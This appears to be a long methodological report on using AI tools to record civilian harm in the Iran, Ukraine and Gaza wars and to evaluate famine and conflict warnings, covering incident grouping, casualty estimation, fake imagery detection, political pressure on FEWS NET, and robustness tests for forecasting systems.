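| Filter | Rank posts by the chance that they describe harm | Burying a badly documented attack |
| Group | Suggest which posts describe the same attack | Splitting one attack or joining two |
| Locate | Suggest a place from names, signs and landmarks | Choosing another village with the same name |
| Grade sources | Flag posts with the same wording or images | Counting copies as separate witnesses |
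| Count | Extract the numbers of dead and injured | Adding a subtotal to a total that includes it |
| Publish and correct | Find new posts about an old incident | Replacing a good figure with a newer, worse one |

Finding and counting civilian harm in online reports by hand takes years. In August 2025 Airwars published the last of 5,000 incidents of alleged harm by Russian forces in Syria, after nine years of work.

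### Choosing which posts to read

Between February 2022 and September 2025, Bellingcat staff and volunteers collected and located more than 2,500 incidents of civilian harm in Ukraine, or about 58 a month. They tested the model that ranks Telegram posts as part of this work. According to UDLAP, the model detects language that often accompanies damaged buildings, medical emergencies, casualties and strikes on civilian infrastructure. Keyword searches do this badly because people misspell words and change their slang. Researchers still locate and verify each incident, but the ranking means they see less irrelevant graphic material.

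UDLAP's summary gives no precision or recall figures. For a ranked list, both depend on how far down the researchers read. Another group would need to measure its own precision and recall anyway, because people posting about a different war use different languages, words and channels.

Suppose 10,000 posts arrive in a day, 100 of them describe civilian harm, and the team can read 500. If 85 of the 100 are among the 500 ranked highest, recall is 85% and precision is 17%, compared with a precision of about 1% if the team chose posts at random.

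Measuring that recall is hard because the 15 missed posts are among 9,500 that nobody read. If the team checked a random 500 of them, it would find 0.8 missed posts on average, and nearly half the time it would find none and might conclude the filter was perfect. With less reading, the team could take incidents it learned about another way, such as from a hospital or a local contact, and check how highly the model ranked the posts about them.

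The team should also measure recall by incident, because one attack can produce many posts. Airwars has preserved 192,885 items of evidence for its 12,550 incidents, about 15 per incident. If a filter catches each post 60% of the time, independently of the others, it will catch at least one post for about 99% of attacks that have five posts, but for only 60% of attacks that have one. Most of the attacks it misses would therefore be in places with few phones, where there is already little evidence.

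The performance of similar models in published tests depends heavily on the task. In 2019, developers reported an F₁ score, which weights precision and recall equally, of 0.96 for a system that detected reports of air strikes in Syria on Facebook, Telegram and Twitter. The system cut researchers' time by 50 to 80%. A later classifier for human rights violations in Telegram posts about the war in Ukraine reached an F₂ score of 0.71, 0.38 higher than the general multilingual model it was built on. The two results are only roughly comparable because the tests used different data and scores, but air strikes are probably easier to recognise than rights violations, which depend on who did what to whom.

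An F₂ of 0.71 is also hard to interpret, because a model could get it with 50% precision and 79% recall or with 90% precision and 67% recall. A team with many volunteers would choose the first model, and a team of two might need the second.

Both models are older than today's language models, which can read a post in almost any major language and explain why it seems relevant, but can cost too much to use on every post. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) dealt with this problem when it searched millions of pages of official files for one type of notice. Its *Tech Note on CLEAN* describes using a small classifier to read every page, so that language models and people can concentrate on a fraction of them. Each stage misses some relevant pages, however. If the classifier finds 90% of the relevant pages, the language model keeps 90% of those and the human reader recognises 95% of what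 is left, the group ends up with 77% of the relevant pages.

Reviewers can find what a filter misses by checking the material it did not flag. Human Rights Watch's *Machine-Enabled Forensics* (2026) covers a police raid in Rio de Janeiro rather than a war, but the researchers also had too much material, with 4,400 hours of body-camera video. They trained a model to find moments when something covered a lens. It missed an officer who took off his camera and left it unattended for over an hour, because the camera was still recording a clear picture. The researchers then trained a second model to find scenes that stay the same for a long time. They eventually documented more than 250 obstructions.

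### Translating, locating and grading

A translation error can change a death toll. The Russian word *postradavshie* means people hurt or otherwise affected, but a translator may render it as "victims", which an English reader could take to mean the dead. Arabic speakers use *shahid* (martyr) for both civilians and fighters, so a reader cannot tell from the word whether a dead man was a civilian. A recorder who reads the language should check every post that supplies a number or a victim's status, and can leave the rest to software.

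For each incident, Airwars states how precisely it knows the location, from an exact spot with visual proof to a neighbourhood or district. A language model given a photograph of a street may name a town without giving any way to check it. A researcher still has to match a minaret, a road bend or a row of shops to a satellite image. If nobody can do that, the record should give only the district, since a false exact location could lead someone to attribute the strike to the wrong aircraft or army.

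Airwars has long graded incidents by the strength of the evidence. A claim from a single source is "weak", and a claim from two or more credible sources, together with evidence of strikes nearby, is "fair". The grade is "contested" when people blame different armed forces, and "confirmed" when a military accepts responsibility. Five channels that repeat one resident's post are still one source, and software can help detect the repetition by finding shared phrases and identical pictures. Someone also has to check for fabricated posts and images, which takes different tests.

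These checks may not establish who was responsible. Bellingcat's *Civilian Harm in Ukraine* explains that its investigators check footage for originality, basic manipulation and location, but have not necessarily confirmed who carried out the attack. An agency that used this database to count attacks by each side would be relying on information its compilers did not promise to verify.

Weapon fragments can help establish who is to blame for a strike. Specialists from Armament Research Services review images of munitions in several stages for the Open Source Munitions Portal (OSMP), which links the images to Airwars incidents, according to OSMP. A reporter used the portal to match remnants of a GBU-39 bomb to the 10 August 2024 strike on Gaza's al-Tabi'een school, in which Airwars had identified 89 people by name, according to GIJN. An object detector, a model trained to draw boxes around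 objects in images, could pick out images with possible fragments for the specialists to examine.

Counts of weapons in online images are a poor measure of fighting. When researchers ran an object detector on 7,060 images of the war in Ukraine from 2022, the total number of weapons posted each day was not significantly associated with ACLED's records of clashes and casualties. Counts of land mines, civilian vehicles and military trucks were associated with daily casualties, but the researchers tested many types of object, so some of these associations could be due to chance.

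An agency can test how much the grading depends on who does it by giving two teams the same posts and comparing the incidents they record. Bellingcat (2022) describes a related 2019 trial in which it and the legal group GLAN had experienced investigators test their method on alleged air strikes in Yemen. Adding a third team that uses a language model would show whether the model disagrees with people more often than they disagree with each other.

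### One attack, several reports

On the night of 1 September 2026, strikes hit a wedding on Iran's southern coast. In the Reuters report *Iran war escalation raises concern over civilian death toll*, AlaaElDin and Singh (2026) cited the Iranian Red Crescent as saying that four people died and 67 were hurt at the wedding, and the health minister as saying that US strikes across the country killed 18 people that night. Airwars' *Iran* records five deaths at the wedding (two children and three women) and 67 to 74 people injured.

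Software that treated these as three incidents would add 4, 5 and 18 and report 27 deaths. The true total from these sources is 18, or 19 if the minister did not count the fifth victim at the wedding.

Locations are just as easy to confuse. Reuters placed the wedding near Sirik, in Hormozgan province. Airwars gives the town as Bandar-e Kuhestak and lists the province as Hormozgan in Persian but as Isfahan, which is hundreds of kilometres inland, in English. A program that matched incidents by the English province name would count two attacks instead of one.

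Software can also undercount deaths by treating separate attacks as one. Suppose a strike kills six people in a village house one evening, and a second strike an hour later kills four of the people digging them out. Some posts report six dead, others four, and the next morning a local official says ten people died in the village. Software that treats every figure as a separate attack will count 20 deaths. If it instead treats all the posts as describing one attack and keeps the most common figure, it may record six. It would then also miss the second strike, which a lawyer might consider more serious because it hit rescuers.

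A program that groups posts usually extracts the place, time and toll from each one, scores the similarity of posts that are close in place and time, and joins pairs that score above a threshold. It compares only posts that are close together because a day with 1,000 posts has 499,500 possible pairs. If it compared them all and wrongly joined one pair in a thousand, it would make about 500 false links, and a few of these can merge dozens of attacks into one. But limiting the comparison this way only works if the locations are right, and the Isfahan error would have kept the two wedding reports apart.

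Airwars' *methodology note* defines an incident as all the open-source accounts of alleged harm at a particular moment and place, and treats each incident as "live" so that researchers can update it. A system that suggests which posts describe the same incident should also let researchers revise its groups. Storing every original post with its group lets a researcher undo a bad merge, which isn't possible if the system keeps only a merged summary.

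To test how well software groups posts by attack, an evaluator can have people sort a few hundred posts by hand, then count separately how often the software splits one attack into several and how often it merges different attacks. The evaluator should also run the software with a stricter and a looser threshold for grouping posts. If the total death toll changes from 400 to 650, the published figure should be a range at least that wide.

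### Counting the dead in the Iran war

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel shows how much information people who record civilian harm now have to process. Airwars tracked 1,000 incidents of harm across 14 countries in the 40 days from the start of the war on 28 February 2026 to the ceasefire that paused it on 8 April, or about 25 a day. It published its findings on 19 June, ten weeks after the ceasefire. According to Bellingcat, an internet blackout in Iran had slowed the flow of pictures and videos out of the country.

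Several groups counted the same war in different ways:

| Group | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars | 28 February–23 March | At least 130 incidents of civilian harm in Iran |
| Human Rights Activists in Iran (HRA) | 28 February–23 March | At least 1,443 civilians killed, including 217 children |
| HRA | 28 February–8 April | 6,324 incidents, made up of 12,798 attacks |
| Hengaw | 28 February–8 April | At least 7,650 people killed, of whom 1,030 were civilians |

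The first two rows come from a joint report, Airwars' *Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (2026), but the two groups built their counts separately. HRA's count includes deaths that Airwars may not yet have linked to an incident, so the ratio of the two counts, 11 deaths per incident, is unreliable.

The third row comes from HRANA's *Between Missiles and Repression*. HRA drew on 177 sources, including its own network inside Iran, and does not consider its account of the war complete. HRA's incidents cover the whole US and Israeli campaign, while Airwars counts only incidents with alleged harm to civilians. Comparing HRA's 6,324 with Airwars' 1,000 could wrongly suggest that Airwars missed most of the harm.

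The difference between the civilian death tolls matters more. Hengaw's *At least 7,650 killed in 40 days of war, including 1,030 civilians* (2026) counted fewer civilian deaths in 40 days than HRA had in 24. Both groups give minimums, so neither figure disproves the other. They may have had different sources or disagreed about who was a civilian, such as a conscript at home or a policeman. By Hengaw's figures, 13.5% of the dead were civilians. If Hengaw's total and HRA's civilian count were both right, the share would be at least 19%. A language model that extracts "civilians killed" from both groups' pages would reproduce this disagreement without resolving it.

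Relying on public reports can also distort percentages. Common Dreams' *Vance Says US 'Never Targets Civilians'* (2026) states that 77% of US attacks in the first 40 days damaged civilian infrastructure or harmed civilians. If the data came largely from public reports, the real share was probably lower, because an attack on a city street is much more likely to produce posts than one on a remote missile base. The number of harmful attacks could still be too low.

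### Estimating the deaths on no list

If two lists of victims overlap, statisticians can estimate how many people are on neither. The simplest version, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people on each list, m is the number on both, and N is the estimated total. Suppose a hospital lists 600 dead, relatives report 400 online, and 240 names are on both lists. The hospital recorded 240 of the relatives' 400, or 60%. If it also recorded 60% of all the dead, the estimated total is 600 / 0.6 = 1,000. The two lists together contain 760 different people, so about 240 deaths are on neither.

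The formula assumes that both lists cover the same population and period, that neither contains false entries, and that the matching is correct. It also assumes that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. Matching errors can change the estimate a lot. If software misses 40 of the 240 matches because relatives spelled the names differently, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,200. If it instead adds 60 false matches between people with common names, the estimate falls to 800.

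The last assumption often fails because the same people tend to be missing from both lists. In this invented case, 1,000 people have died, half of them in a town with a hospital and good phone coverage:

| | Deaths | On the hospital list | On the relatives' list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 500 | 450 | 300 | 270 |
| Remote villages | 500 | 150 | 100 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 300 |

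The formula gives 600 × 400 / 300, or 800 deaths, a fifth below the true total of 1,000. Applied separately to the town and the villages, it correctly gives 500 for each. Analysts therefore split the lists by area, age and sex when they can. With three or more lists, they can also estimate how strongly pairs of lists depend on each other. Even many lists cannot account for people who had no chance of being on any of them, such as a family that died together in a house no one has searched.

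In a January 2025 *Lancet* paper on deaths in Gaza, Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues compared the health ministry's hospital records, the ministry's online survey asking people to report deaths, and obituaries on social media. They estimated 64,260 deaths from traumatic injury by 30 June 2024 (95% interval 55,298 to 78,525). The ministry's count was 37,877, or 41% lower.

Two of the three lists came from the ministry, whose figures Israeli officials have long disputed. The hospital records could have included some people who died of illness, which would make the estimate too high. Obituaries seldom give an identity number, so matching them depends heavily on names, and every missed match also pushes the estimate up. But both the survey and the obituaries depended on a surviving relative or friend with an internet connection, which would tend to make the estimate too low. The estimate covers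 fighters as well as civilians and leaves out deaths from hunger and disease.

A later household survey gave some independent support. Michael Spagat and colleagues interviewed 2,000 households in Gaza and estimated about 75,000 violent deaths by early January 2025, with a range of roughly 64,000 to 87,000. The survey did not use the ministry's lists, and its estimate was also well above the ministry's count. Surveys can miss deaths in households where everyone died, because no one is left to interview.

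The method is much harder to apply to the incident counts from Iran. Airwars and HRA define incidents differently. Both also rely on open sources, so they are likely to miss the same attacks. HRA's contacts inside the country make its list partly independent of Airwars's, but to use the formula, an analyst would need to separate the incidents that HRA learned about only from those contacts.

### What militaries record

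Armed forces know things that no outside recorder can, such as the time, target and weapon of each strike, but their harm records may still leave out the information needed to judge the tools they use. In February 2024, during a night of US attacks on more than 85 targets, an air strike in Iraq hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. That month, the chief technology officer of US Central Command told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped to identify targets through Project Maven, a system that searches images, video and radar data for possible targets.

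The military accepted the death and sent the family a letter of condolence in January 2025. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike* (2026) reports that its reporters and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson first replied that there was no sign that anyone had used AI in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes its technology officer had described. If the second answer is right, the first can mean only that the investigators found no record of AI use, which is weak evidence that AI was not used if no such records existed.

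Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and has so far found none that examined the technology used to choose the target. Without that information, nobody can work out how often AI-assisted strikes kill civilians compared with other strikes. Airwars also reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in desert terrain such as western Iraq, but that figure can't be linked to deaths unless strike records show when operators relied on the system. Labelling AI use is possible, since the US agency that runs Maven already attaches a standard notice to intelligence products made with AI.

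The lack of a label showing which strikes used AI also limits what outsiders can find. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early US use of AI targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after its introduction, with no evidence that the technology had reduced it. This undercuts claims that AI had already made strikes there safer, but it can't show that AI caused the rise, because the number of strikes, the rules for approving them or the kind of target may also have changed. A fair comparison would need strikes from the same months and places, with a record of which ones used AI.

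Militaries also accept few of the civilian deaths that outsiders report. By 2023, the UK had admitted killing one civilian in eight years of bombing Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Airwars and The Guardian found evidence of at least six strikes in Mosul that had harmed civilians and were probably British. In Responsible Statecraft's *The US kill count in Iran makes the phrase ‘precision strikes’ absurd* (2026), the journalist Azmat Khan accuses the Pentagon of still obscuring the truth about civilian deaths.

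Militaries do sometimes accept that they killed large numbers of civilians. In a 2026 report to Congress, the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen the year before had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Airwars had documented the Yemen campaign strike by strike before the report appeared. A military's acceptance can therefore confirm an outside record, but its silence is weak evidence about whether a death occurred. A model trained to predict "confirmed" incidents would learn to predict which deaths governments admit.

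## Testing for manipulation and political pressure

Governments that acknowledge few of the civilian deaths they cause have a reason to care how others count the dead, as do their enemies and the donors who pay for famine warnings. An evaluator has to ask who would gain from a particular error, how they could cause it, and whether anyone would notice.

| Who | What they might gain from | How they could affect the inputs | How they could affect the model or publication |
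|---|---|---|---|
| A force accused of an attack | A low count, or blame on the other side | Cut phone links, keep investigators out | Dispute the figures, press satellite companies to hold back images |
| Its opponent | A high count | Post old, altered or invented footage | Promote the highest estimate |
| The government of a hungry country | No famine warning, which protects its reputation, or a severe one, which brings aid | Decide where survey teams may go | Refuse to endorse a finding |
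| A donor government | No warning where it has cut aid or supports one side | Stop paying for surveys | Ask for a report's withdrawal, drop a country |
| An aid agency | A severe warning, which raises money | Survey the worst areas first | Argue for a higher phase |
| The system's provider | A good score | Choose test data that suit the model | Move a threshold after seeing the results, delete old forecasts |

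A motive doesn't prove that anyone acted on it, so the table is mainly a guide to which tests to run. Aid agencies, for instance, have a reason to inflate hunger figures, yet IPC analysts tend to undercount.

### Fake images of the Iran war

In the 2026 war, the Tehran Times, a state-linked newspaper, posted two satellite images on X as the "before" and "after" of an Iranian strike on an American radar in Qatar. The post had more than 950,000 views. According to DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026), the site was a US naval base in Bahrain. The "before" image matched a Google Earth picture from February 2025, down to the positions of the vehicles, and the "after" image was AI-generated. Google's detection tool found the company's hidden watermark in the "after" image, according to AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*.

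But Iran had attacked the base in Bahrain, and genuine satellite images show the damage. Al Jazeera also reported that two missiles had hit the base in Qatar. A recorder who accepted the fake would have entered invented damage in the wrong country, and one who dismissed the story because of it could have missed two real attacks. Researchers should therefore judge the image and the event separately.

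An account on X used the logo of MizarVision, a Chinese satellite-analysis company that publishes only on Chinese platforms, to post a fake picture of burning oil facilities in Qatar. The picture had a real layout of oil tanks, with copies of the same smoke plume added on top. Another image appeared to show that US and Israeli jets had bombed an aircraft painted on the ground, but its coordinates were gibberish, according to Dawn's *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*. *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026) describes false posts made without AI, in which people shared old footage as new.

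Fact-checkers caught these fakes partly because the forgers made careless mistakes, such as repeating plumes and including meaningless coordinates. More careful forgers would avoid these, so the known cases don't indicate how many fakes went unnoticed.

The best check on a suspicious satellite image is a genuine one of the same place, taken soon afterwards. Many companies restricted such images during the war to keep armed forces from using them for targeting. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* points out that the lack of real images helps fakes spread. Free radar data can sometimes be used instead to check an image of a large collapsed building, but not an image of a fire.

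One person can run ten fake accounts that pose as independent analysts, and software that looks for copied wording will miss the link if a language model phrases the same claim ten ways. Recorders should look for details that one person could not easily invent, such as footage of the same strike from two streets, or a hospital record that matches a name in a post.

### How often detectors catch fakes

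Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, tested detection tools on crisis footage. They collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other events, then gave each clip's first frame and a description of the clip to up to nine video generators to produce a continuation. This yielded 16,056 fake videos.

Seven older detectors had areas under the ROC curve of 68% to 99% in earlier public tests. On the crisis clips, the seven detectors' average for each generator was between 44% and 57%, where 50% is no better than guessing. In 26 of the 63 detector-generator pairs, the detector tended to rate the real clips as more suspicious than the fakes.

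ForgeLens was one of the two detectors that most often ranked first. When the researchers set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of real clips, it caught 18% of the fakes from open-source generators and 10% of those from commercial ones. If a recorder collected 1,000 clips, including 50 fakes from commercial generators, and deleted everything ForgeLens flagged at that threshold, they would remove about 5 fakes and 48 real clips.

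Sharing makes detection even harder. Liang and colleagues simulated the processing that videos undergo when people share them on social media. Models trained specifically to spot AI-generated video caught 46% of the fakes before this processing and 1.4% afterwards. At the lower rate, if 5% of the videos were fake, about 4.9% of those that passed the test would still be fake, even if the model never flagged a real one.

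People did somewhat better. Reviewers recognised 69% of the fakes from open-source generators but only 53% of those from commercial ones. All five reviewers judged 633 of the fakes to be real. On these, Google's Gemini model had a balanced accuracy of about 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on real clips and on fakes.

These results cover ten kinds of event, so detectors might do better or worse on war footage alone. The clips also had no sound, and investigators can use evidence the detectors did not have, such as who posted a video first. But matching a video's location to a satellite map, a standard check, would often fail to expose these fakes. Their first frame is real, so an investigator could match the street and wrongly conclude that the whole video was genuine. The investigator also needs evidence of what happens later in the clip,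 such as damage visible in another source.

Google's watermark is strong evidence that someone used Google's AI on an image, but its absence is weak evidence that the image is real, because other generators don't add it. DW reported that a detection tool had rated one fake as AI-generated with 73% confidence, and warned that such tools produce false positives. Unless someone has checked the tool's calibration on similar images, nobody knows how often a 73% rating is right.

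### The withdrawn warning for northern Gaza

On 23 December 2024, FEWS NET warned that famine was imminent in northern Gaza. Knickmeyer (2024), in *Aid groups concerned after U.S. says it pushed retraction of famine warning*, reported that USAID, which funded the network, had asked it to withdraw the warning. Jack Lew, the US ambassador to Israel, had publicly called the data "outdated and inaccurate", mainly because nobody knew how many of the remaining 65,000 to 75,000 people had fled in recent weeks.

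USAID gave a technical reason. It said it had seen the report before publication, found discrepancies in the population estimates and other data, and asked FEWS NET to explain how these affected its findings. According to USAID, it raised these concerns before Lew spoke, and the network published without resolving them. An Israeli foreign ministry spokesman accused FEWS NET of spreading lies.

Critics saw political interference. Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, suggested that the Biden administration was worried about its support for Israel. Scott Paul of Oxfam America accused Lew of using his political power to undermine an expert agency, though Paul took no position on whether the report was accurate.

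The main factual question is whether uncertainty about the population size changed the finding. FEWS NET had written that its assessment held even if only 10,000 people remained. It projected that deaths from hunger and related causes would reach 2 to 15 a day between January and March. That range may be the famine threshold of two deaths a day per 10,000 people, applied to the smallest and largest plausible populations, 10,000 and 75,000. If so, a smaller population would lower the number of deaths without changing the classification, unless fewer people meant much more food for each person.

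A rough calculation supports FEWS NET's claim that its conclusion about famine did not depend on the population figure alone. Aid groups said that only about a dozen trucks of food and water had arrived since October. If each had carried 20 tonnes of flour and nothing else, 10,000 people sharing it over 80 days would have had 300 grams a day each. That is about 1,100 kilocalories, roughly half of what aid agencies plan for. For 70,000 people, it would be about 160 kilocalories. The calculation leaves out stored food and any deliveries the aid groups missed, so it can't prove that famine was coming.

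Jewish Insider's *USAID-backed report about famine in Gaza taken down after criticism* (2024) dates the removal to the evening of 24 December. Two days later, Knickmeyer found that the link still worked, although the website no longer listed the report among its latest updates. According to Common Dreams, the website had a note that a new version with updated data was due in January. FEWS NET's Gaza page lists no reports between 12 November 2024 and 22 August 2025.

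USAID's concerns could have been sound even if its request was politically motivated. The IPC handled a similar disagreement differently in June 2024. Its review panel rejected an earlier famine projection for northern Gaza and published its reasons so that outsiders could compare the two arguments.

### When a donor stops the warnings

In late January 2025, the US freeze on foreign aid took the whole network offline. According to Devex's *USAID-funded famine early warning system goes offline due to aid freeze*, one humanitarian official feared the loss would be devastating for vulnerable communities. The freeze stopped almost all US aid programmes, so it is weak evidence that anyone wanted to suppress famine warnings in particular.

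The network could not simply restart when the government reversed its decision. In March, its main contractor, Chemonics, was still owed at least $100 million and had laid off more than 60% of its US staff, according to Devex's *Will the world's next famine go unseen?*. NPR reported that the suspension lasted six months. When the network returned, officials expected the State Department to take over its management, according to Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID's flagship famine warning system, is back online*. FEWS NET's website still states that its information does not represent the government's views. That may protect what analysts write, but the government can still stop them from publishing.

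In August 2026, FEWS NET stopped reporting on Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen. NPR reported that Jeremy Konyndyk, the president of Refugees International, saw only a grey outline of Somalia when he checked the network's map. Shah (2026), in *Statement From Dr. Rajiv J. Shah, President of The Rockefeller Foundation*, estimated that the halt removed information on 38.1 million people expected to face crisis-level hunger or worse.

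The State Department told NPR that coverage of a country had always varied with need, policy priorities, access, cost-efficiency and other factors. Need can't explain the halt in Somalia, where FEWS NET's *Multiple areas across the south face a risk of Famine* (2026) projected in June that between 6 and 7 million people would need food aid at the peak in late 2026. Konyndyk believes that officials did not want their own system to document the damage from their aid cuts. The US had cut aid to all three countries, which fits this view, but it had also cut aid to many others. A better test would check whether, across all the countries the network covers, reporting stopped more often where cuts were deepest, after allowing for cost and access.

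On 31 August, the State Department promised that reporting on the three countries would resume in September. An agency that uses the network should check for a new, dated outlook for each country rather than rely on the promise. NPR also reported that the network had published nothing on Gaza since the autumn of 2025.

In September, IPC's *A new risk of Famine arises* (2026) warned that floods could cause famine in Somalia. In November, *Millions face high levels of acute food insecurity and malnutrition* (2026) withdrew the famine warning for displaced people in Baidoa because the worst floods had not come. It left the projections for the rest of the country unchanged and put 5.3 million people in Phase 3 or worse. FEWS NET's June warning had covered a much wider area, including farming and herding areas in four regions. An agency that switched from one source to the other would have seen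 the number of people in need fall by at least 700,000, even if conditions had stayed the same.

### Governments that reject the findings

Sudan's government suspended its participation in the IPC in December 2024, just before a report that found famine spreading. Reuters reported that the agriculture minister had accused the IPC of publishing unreliable reports that undermined the country's sovereignty. The IPC's review panel can assess famine without the government's agreement, so the suspension could not block the finding, but it could make surveys harder to carry out and give other governments a reason to doubt the result.

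Michelle Jurkovich, a food aid researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, told NPR that a system loses credibility when governments can influence it, including by deciding where staff may collect data. This influence is hard to see in a finished report. If a government keeps survey teams out of the worst district, the published average can be correct for the places they visited but far too low for the country.

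A government's objection may also be right, so an evaluator should judge the evidence it offers. Analysts can check the evidence when a critic names a faulty survey or supplies a better population count, but they cannot check a general complaint about national dignity.

### Published maps that help the wrong people

A map that shows aid workers where hungry people are can also help armed groups predict where food convoys will go. According to NPR, US officials used FEWS NET's data in 2024 to choose towns and counties for airdrops in Sudan's Nuba Mountains. FEWS NET reports that the armed group Al-Shabaab taxes civilians in Somalia and is taking control of supply routes there. Publishing a district's hunger phase probably reveals little that people there don't already know, but including delivery dates and routes would be far more dangerous.

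Forecasts of violence could similarly help an armed group guess where peacekeepers will be sent or which roads families will use to flee. It is hard to measure how often this happens because armed groups don't reveal what they read. Before publishing each item, an agency can still ask who needs that much detail and how soon. The public might get a forecast by province, while local protection staff get forecasts for individual grid squares on a restricted site. Delaying publication would protect some people but could leave others without a warning, so it suits records of past attacks better than forecasts.

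Records of past attacks can expose witnesses. A video filmed from a flat may show which window the person stood at, and an old post may include a name, a face or a phone number. Collecting thousands of posts in one database makes these details easier to find. Recorders should keep the originals in a restricted archive and, if the witness could still be in danger, leave names and links out of the public version. They should also test whether the public record reveals too much by asking a colleague who has seen nothing else to try to identify the witness.

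### Removing one source at a time

The evaluator should run all the tests below on an offline copy of the system, so that no invented report reaches the public record.

The evaluator first removes one data source and compares the new forecasts with the originals. The evaluator must mark the removed data as missing, not as zero. If the model can't handle missing data, the provider has to retrain it without that source. In an invented example, the system raises an alarm when the chance of a hunger crisis passes 40%.

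| District | All sources | Without local news | Without official prices | Without surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 55% | 60% | 58% |
| B | 48% | 12% | 49% | 47% |
| C | 15% | 14% | 51% | 16% |

District A's alarm does not depend on any one source. District B's depends on local news, so an analyst should check whether the stories are true and come from more than one reporter. In District C, official prices are lowering the risk estimate. They may be correct, but if the government sets them or has a reason to report them as low, an analyst should call local market traders to check them.

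Sources can also fail together, so the evaluator should repeat the test by removing all the media that one government licenses, and then all the data that one donor funds. Before the 2025 shutdown, the donor test would have meant removing FEWS NET together with any surveys that also relied on US money.

### Adding plausible false reports

To test a system that records attacks, the evaluator mixes invented reports with verified ones. The fakes should resemble those that fact-checkers have exposed, such as an old video with a new date. The staff who check reports should not know which are which. The evaluator counts both the fakes they accept and the genuine reports they reject, because a team that fears being fooled may start to ignore real victims. If the team accepts none of 20 fakes, its true acceptance rate could still be as high as about 14%, so one small test is not enough. Before testing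 a detector on videos, the evaluator should send them through the messaging apps that witnesses use.

To test a forecasting model, the evaluator adds a few false reports of violence to the input data for a quiet district, then gradually adds more, and notes when the forecast crosses the alarm threshold. If a handful of posts from new accounts is enough to cross it, the provider can limit how much any one channel counts, or require a second kind of evidence before raising an alarm. The provider should tell the evaluator how many false reports it takes, but should not publish the number.

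The reverse test imitates censorship. The evaluator deletes half of the genuine reports from a violent district, then nearly all of them, and checks how far the predicted level of violence falls. If it falls to the level of a peaceful district, the system needs a warning that appears whenever reports suddenly stop.

### Logging every change

A log should record every change to a published figure, with the old and new values, the date, the reason and anyone outside the team who asked for the change. It must also include withdrawn reports and missed publication dates. For the northern Gaza warning, such a log would have shown when USAID sent its comments, what the agency asked for and what the analysts replied, all of which are still in dispute.

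A log also allows a simple test for bias. Suppose an organisation revised 20 death tolls after officials complained, and 18 of the revisions lowered the figure. If increases and decreases were equally likely, at least 18 decreases would occur by chance about once in 5,000 times. This result would justify asking an outsider to review the 18 cases, but it would not prove that the officials were wrong, since they may complain mainly about figures that really are too high. The evaluator should also compare the 20 revisions with those that no official requested, because late reports usually push death tolls up.

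An agency that depends on another organisation's data can use its saved copies of each release as a log. It should also set an alert for missed publication dates, so that staff don't have to discover gaps by chance.

### Comparing with an independent source

Two sources are independent only if they use different data. Ideally, they also have different funders. Two hunger maps built from the same household survey will agree even if someone has tampered with the survey.

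In November 2026, the IPC placed acute malnutrition among displaced people in Baidoa in its "critical" phase, which means that 15% to 29.9% of children are acutely malnourished. Doctors Without Borders had earlier found that half of the children under five in camps near the city were malnourished, according to NPR. The two results may not conflict, because the charity may have visited different camps, measured children before conditions improved, or included children whose growth had slowed over years. An evaluator would ask both organisations which camps they covered, when, and how they measured malnutrition.

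If those details explain the gap, the two sources support each other. If not, the agency should fund a small new survey before relying on the lower figure, because 50% would be far above the famine threshold for malnutrition.

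## Checking whether warnings lead to protection

A forecast that has passed every earlier test may still protect nobody. Someone has to receive it, change a decision because of it, and get help to people before the harm occurs, and then the help has to work. Accuracy scores don't measure any of these steps, so an evaluator needs separate evidence for each.

| Step | Good evidence | What providers often offer instead |
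|---|---|---|
| The right person received the warning | Name, date and time of delivery | Downloads and page views |
| A decision changed | A dated record of what the agency would have done otherwise | A statement that staff "use" the forecasts |
| Help came in time | Delivery dates set against the date of the harm | The date the money was released |
| People were safer | Comparison with similar people who got no warning or late help | The number of people reached |

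### Who uses the VIEWS forecasts

A UN fund for crisis data pays for part of VIEWS and asks for a yearly report on the results. In February 2026 PRIO told the fund that governments rarely tell the VIEWS team how they use its forecasts, because the subject is politically sensitive. The team knows that the British, German and Canadian governments use the forecasts for internal planning. It also knows that several organisations in crisis areas consult them, among other material, before making decisions, but it doesn't know how much weight the forecasts carry.

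The fund asked for at least three cases in which the data had informed a decision with measurable results. PRIO listed four: a project with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the Canadian forecasting contest, talks with OCHA about automatic alerts, and a funding proposal with WFP. Nobody had yet received earlier aid in any of these cases. PRIO still gave the project top marks for strengthening its partners' early warning and early action, reasoning that VIEWS is the leading public system and free to use. That is a good reason to expect decision-makers to use VIEWS, but it isn't evidence that they do. The 5,500 downloads from OCHA's data platform in 2025 aren't evidence of this either, because a student's download counts the same as one by a minister's adviser.

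### The state of FAO's early-action fund

The FAO project comes closest to linking VIEWS forecasts to funding. Its Financing for Shock-Driven Food Crisis Facility is meant to pay for help before a food crisis peaks, and VIEWS is developing the conflict risk index that would help trigger payments. G7 leaders endorsed the facility in June 2024, according to FAO.

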